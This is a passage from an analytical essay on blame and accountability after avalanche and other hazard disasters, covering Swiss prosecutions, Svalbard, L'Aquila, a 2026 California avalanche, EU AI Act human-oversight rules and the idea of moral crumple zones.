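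That day's forecast had warned that people could trigger avalanches from below, so travelling beneath a steep slope was as risky as being on it. A perfect map of the ground directly under the skiers would therefore not have made the route safe.

The three survivors also said that each had noticed the slope above becoming steeper than 30 degrees just before the accident, but none had mentioned it. They blamed their familiarity with one another, their trust in the group's experience and the fact that the friend who died had skied in the area before. These are memories of a traumatic event, but they suggest that the group had information the map lacked and did not act on it.

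Hartmann and Smith cite both accidents as possible examples of a "digital expert halo", in which data looks more reliable than it is because it appears on a screen. They acknowledge that many of the links they draw between technology and accidents are suggestive rather than proven.

Neither accident is a clear case of automation bias. The Silverton group relied on a map without checking it, but had no conflicting measurement of the slope. The Wyoming group saw conflicting evidence, but may have kept quiet because of one another rather than the map.

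The accidents also can't show whether slope shading makes skiing more dangerous overall, because investigators study groups that got into trouble. If a group changes its route because of the shading and comes home safely, nobody writes an accident report. To measure the effect, researchers would need to know how often skiers with and without these maps enter dangerous terrain.

### Criminal investigations in Switzerland

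A prosecutor must decide whether to charge someone, even if an accident investigator leaves the cause open. Swiss authorities must investigate any unusual death, including one in an avalanche. In *Legal Consequences of Fatal Avalanche Accidents in the European Alps*, Schweizer and Harvey examined 158 accidents that killed 216 people in the ten winters from 1994/95 to 2003/04. They knew of a criminal investigation in 47 cases and suspected that in most of the others it was immediately clear that nobody was criminally liable.

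| Who was under investigation | Cases | Closed without charges | Conviction or penalty | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides, instructors and volunteer leaders | 20 | 9 | 3 | Guide died in 6, acquittal in 1, unknown in 1 |
| Safety staff for ski areas, roads or villages | 15 | 12 | 2 | Acquittal in 1 |
| Members of unguided groups | 8 | 8 | 0 | None |
| Cases where one group's avalanche hit another | 4 | 2 | 2 | None |

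Seven investigations, or 15%, ended in a conviction or penalty. One of these convictions, over an avalanche that killed 12 people at Evolène in 1999, was still under appeal when Schweizer and Harvey wrote.

The paper concludes that 15% to 20% of fatal accidents led to a verdict against an avalanche professional, but its counts give roughly that figure only as a share of investigations. The five cases against guides, leaders and safety staff make up about 3% of all 158 accidents.

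Sentences rarely exceeded one or two months in prison, and offenders almost never had to serve them. Insurance usually covers compensation, but professionals have to face criminal charges personally, so even an investigation that ends without charges can be a serious worry.

Some guides believed that a fatal accident at danger level 3 would almost automatically lead to charges. Of the 14 cases in which a guided group's leader survived, nine happened at forecast level 3 and five at level 2. All three verdicts against leaders came from level 3 cases, but this would happen about 23% of the time even if the danger level made no difference. The other six level 3 cases had no known verdict against the leader.

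Swiss legal practice treats the forecast as one piece of evidence, so overriding it is not negligent in itself. Guides may act on their own observations if these suggest a lower danger than forecast, and must act on them if they suggest a higher one. A forecast of danger level 5 does not automatically oblige a village to evacuate houses in its most exposed zone, because the safety service has to assess the local slope.

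In avalanche cases, courts rely heavily on an appointed expert, who must judge people's conduct by what they could have known beforehand. Schweizer and Harvey call it "completely unprofessional" to argue that a slope must have been visibly dangerous because it slid. Judging conduct by what people could have known protects them from some of the hindsight bias that affects jurors in malpractice experiments. Written records of a decision also help, although in one case a missing record did not decide the verdict because the profession had no agreed way of keeping one.

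Taking the most active precaution did not always protect safety staff from prosecution. One ski patroller accepted a penalty after the patrol used explosives to trigger an avalanche without warning the driver of a snow-grooming machine, who died. In a non-fatal case from 1999, two members of a village's safety service received a short suspended sentence and a fine after blasting caused unexpected damage.

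The survey found no rise in prosecutions, even after the disastrous winter of 1998/99. But it covers only a few old cases in one country, and rules differ elsewhere. Under Italian law at the time, triggering an avalanche was punishable by one to five years in prison, even if it was accidental and harmed no one, though prosecutors rarely pursued harmless cases. *Avalanches and Law* (Kruse, 2015) reports that Italian courts had since limited criminal liability in principle to avalanches large enough to count as a natural hazard.

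### Two avalanches in Svalbard

Longyearbyen, the main town in the Norwegian archipelago of Svalbard, has houses directly below steep slopes. On 19 December 2015, an avalanche hit some of these houses, killing two people and destroying 11 residential buildings. In *Snow Avalanches and Accountability*, Gunnarsdóttir, Hancock and Eckerstorfer compare what officials knew before this avalanche with what they knew before another 14 months later.

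In 2015, the authorities had general information about the danger but no system for using it to make daily decisions. The Norwegian Geotechnical Institute had assessed the slopes and recommended protective measures. Observers had posted six descriptions of the snow layers online, and these showed weak snow beneath the surface. Weather forecasters had warned of a major storm, and winds of almost 30 metres per second piled more than two metres of snow onto the slope. But the town had no active avalanche forecasting service, and nobody warned or evacuated the residents.

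A criminal investigation considered whether the Governor of Svalbard, the local council and the coal company that owned the buildings had been negligent. The regional prosecutor dismissed the case, and the parents of a two-year-old girl who had died appealed the decision. In November 2017, the bureau that took over the case found no proof of criminal liability.

The bureau accepted that the council had reports about hazards on the slope. But it found that people had expected, from experience, only small slides that would stop short of the houses, and that there had been no concrete sign of a particular danger before that day. Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues describe the hazard as well documented. Both descriptions can be true, because a report may establish that avalanches can reach a neighbourhood without showing that one is likely tomorrow. The town had no forecasting service to judge when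 the known hazard became an immediate danger.

After the first avalanche, the town set up a local forecasting programme with regular snow observations and clearer rules for evacuation. Officials evacuated the neighbourhood several times over the following months. On the morning of 21 February 2017, forecasters raised the regional danger level to 4 because of snowfall and strong wind, but nobody warned the residents below the slope. An avalanche destroyed two apartment buildings where more than 25 people lived, without killing anyone.

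The new programme gave the forecasters better information than the town had in 2015, but they missed the danger on the upper part of the slope. They had no useful measurements from there, and nobody had ever seen an avalanche start there. They had based their assessment on the lower part, where there was much less snow.

Since then, the town has installed barriers above the area hit in 2015, and forecasters have begun using laser scans to measure snow depth across the slope. These scans address the gap in the 2017 assessment more directly than a stricter rule about danger levels would. Gunnarsdóttir and colleagues also report that experts still wanted clearer roles, because confusion over who decides could delay or worsen a decision.

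Fear of prosecution may not explain the evacuations after 2015, because the town had also gained forecasters, observations and procedures, any of which could have led to more evacuations. The failure to evacuate in February 2017 happened before the criminal case was finally settled, so an unresolved case did not guarantee caution.

Norwegian courts have held the authorities responsible rather than the scientists who advise them. Most of the ten experts interviewed in Longyearbyen did not expect personal liability. Those who were less sure included contract consultants and academics who gave informal advice. The investigators also considered each organisation's conduct as a whole, rather than looking for one employee to blame.

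A state can also be liable for failing to warn people. In the Budayeva case of 2008, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible after mudslides struck the town of Tyrnauz in 2000. The authorities had failed to take essential measures, such as warning and evacuating residents.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italian prosecutors charged expert advisers after an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila on 6 April 2009. Small earthquakes had shaken the area for months. Six days before the disaster, experts from the national commission on major risks had met officials there to assess the situation.

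The prosecutors accused six scientists and engineers and one government official of assessing the earthquake risk superficially and giving residents false reassurance. They accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, although news reports often described the trial as an attempt to punish scientists for failing to do so. The official, Bernardo De Bernardinis of the Civil Protection Department, had told a television interviewer that the small shocks were favourable because they released energy. Seismologists did not regard this as a valid reason for reassurance.

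The prosecutors argued that the reassurance had changed what people did. Some families in L'Aquila traditionally spent the night outside after a strong shock. Relatives testified that some victims had stayed indoors that night because they believed the experts had ruled out a serious earthquake.

In October 2012, the trial court convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. In November 2014, an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and engineers and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld the appeal court's decisions in November 2015.

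The final outcome therefore distinguishes between assessing a risk and reassuring the public about it. Suppose the probability of a destructive earthquake in the next week is 1 in 1,000. That may be too low to justify evacuating a city, but it is a poor reason to tell residents that there is no danger, especially if some of them can easily take their own precautions.

Many scientists warned after the first verdict that experts would protect themselves by issuing more alarms or refusing to give advice. This is plausible, but it seems that no one has published counts of Italian warnings and false alarms from before and after the verdict. More warnings alone would not prove defensive behaviour, because the hazards might have increased or forecasters might have gained better instruments. A study would need to show that experts issued warnings at lower probabilities than before, and preferably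 compare Italy with a similar country that had no such trial.

### The California avalanche of 2026

On 17 February 2026, an avalanche near Castle Peak in California killed three guides and six clients of Blackbird Mountain Guides. Their group of 15 was leaving remote huts during a storm. Quarnstrom (2026) reports in *Backcountry Guide Company Behind Tahoe Avalanche Tragedy Closes Business* that the Sierra Avalanche Center had issued avalanche warnings and that the danger was high.

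Blackbird Mountain Guides commissioned Don Sharaf, an avalanche professional, to investigate. He found that the avalanche hit the group on wooded ground that sloped only 10 to 11 degrees, according to a company press release in South Tahoe Now's *Blackbird Mountain Guides releases preliminary findings on February's fatal avalanche* (2026). GPS data suggested that the skiers had tried two or three times to cross a creek to get farther from the steep slope, but open water and vertical banks probably stopped them.

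As in Wyoming, the gentle ground was within reach of an avalanche from above. The skiers were bunched together. Sharaf thought this was most likely because the guides did not recognise that they were in an avalanche path (Gegan, 2026, *New Report Sheds Light on Leadup to Castle Peak Avalanche*). Another route was available, but it crossed private land whose owners had pursued trespassers. The avalanche's trigger remains unknown.

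The state's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, was harsher, fining the company $151,300 for seven alleged violations, according to ABC News' *Backcountry guide company faces $150K in fines after state's deadliest avalanche* (2026). The largest fine, $81,000, was for failing to correct the hazard of travelling in avalanche terrain when the danger was rated high. KUNR's *Cal/OSHA fines Blackbird Mountain Guides more than $150,000 over deadly avalanche* (2026) reports that the regulator considered this failure wilful.

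The company appealed, saying it had followed all the rules and that a mountain, unlike a construction site, is not a controlled workplace. If the largest fine stands, Californian guiding companies may have to treat a high danger rating much more like a rule than Swiss guides do. That would make responsibility clearer but could also discourage guides from relying on local observations that point to a safe route.

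The criminal inquiry had produced no reported charges by mid-November 2026. The county sheriff had passed the results to the district attorney, and in August Cal/OSHA was still conducting a separate review for possible criminal charges. KQED's *Blackbird Mountain Guides Ceases Operations After Tahoe Avalanche* reports that the company had gone out of business by 13 November. Neither the closure nor the lack of charges so far shows whether anyone committed a crime.

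### What EU law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

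The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, as appropriate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
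- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

These rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the act lists as high-risk, including some in courts and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. The list does not mention avalanche forecasting, and Switzerland is outside the EU, so the act is a useful comparison for SLF's forecasters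 but does not obviously bind them.

Article 14 covers much of what overseers need for real power and knowledge. But the experiments with trained students and physicians suggest that awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself.

The article also explicitly covers only relying too much on an aid's output, not rejecting its good advice. The requirement to understand the system's abilities could help prevent the second error, but only if organisations also check whether their overseers' overrides are right.

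### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that a law requiring a human overseer may also make that person the one blamed when the system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, even if they had little control over it, and this protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

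Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The aircraft's autopilot disconnected after ice blocked its speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised, a problem Bainbridge had warned about in 1983. The pilots made serious errors, but designers and managers had helped create the situation they faced.

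If an inquiry stops at the operator's error, the company can replace the operator and keep the system that made the error likely, so the next operator faces the same problem.

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. American accident investigators named this distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly and not supervising its drivers properly. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

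This case partly supports Elish. Uber chose to rely on long, uneventful monitoring, which Bainbridge thought people do badly. But the driver still had some control and could have put the phone away. An overseer is in a moral crumple zone to the extent that their blame exceeds their control, and people can disagree about how much control an overseer had.

Elish's cases show how blame can fall on an operator, but not how often it does. In the Swiss survey, prosecutors closed most investigations without charges, which gives some reason to doubt that they always look for the nearest person to punish. However, most of those accidents involved people judging snow for themselves rather than supervising a machine, so the survey does not directly test Elish's argument.

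The main reply to Elish is that people who suffer harm need someone to answer to them. A defendant held in jail because of a wrong risk score needs a person who can review the case, explain the decision and change it. When a fully automated decision seriously affects someone, EU data protection law generally gives them the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

In most of the eight Swiss investigations of unguided groups, the members said they had decided together, with no formal leader, so prosecutors could hold nobody liable. That may be fair among friends on a ski tour, but it would be much less fair if undefined roles let a hospital, its doctors and the maker of an AI each avoid responsibility by pointing to a shared decision.

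The person who can correct a decision does not have to be the one who pays for the harm it causes or faces punishment. A hospital could name a doctor who must explain a diagnosis and can change it, while the hospital or the manufacturer pays for harm that the doctor could not realistically have prevented. The doctor would still be personally responsible for misconduct within their control, such as approving scans without looking at them.

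In the Svalbard case, compensation was partly separate from punishment. The investigators found no criminal liability, but the parents of the girl who died could still seek compensation without first finding one forecaster or official to punish, because a civil claim generally has a lower barrier than a criminal conviction.
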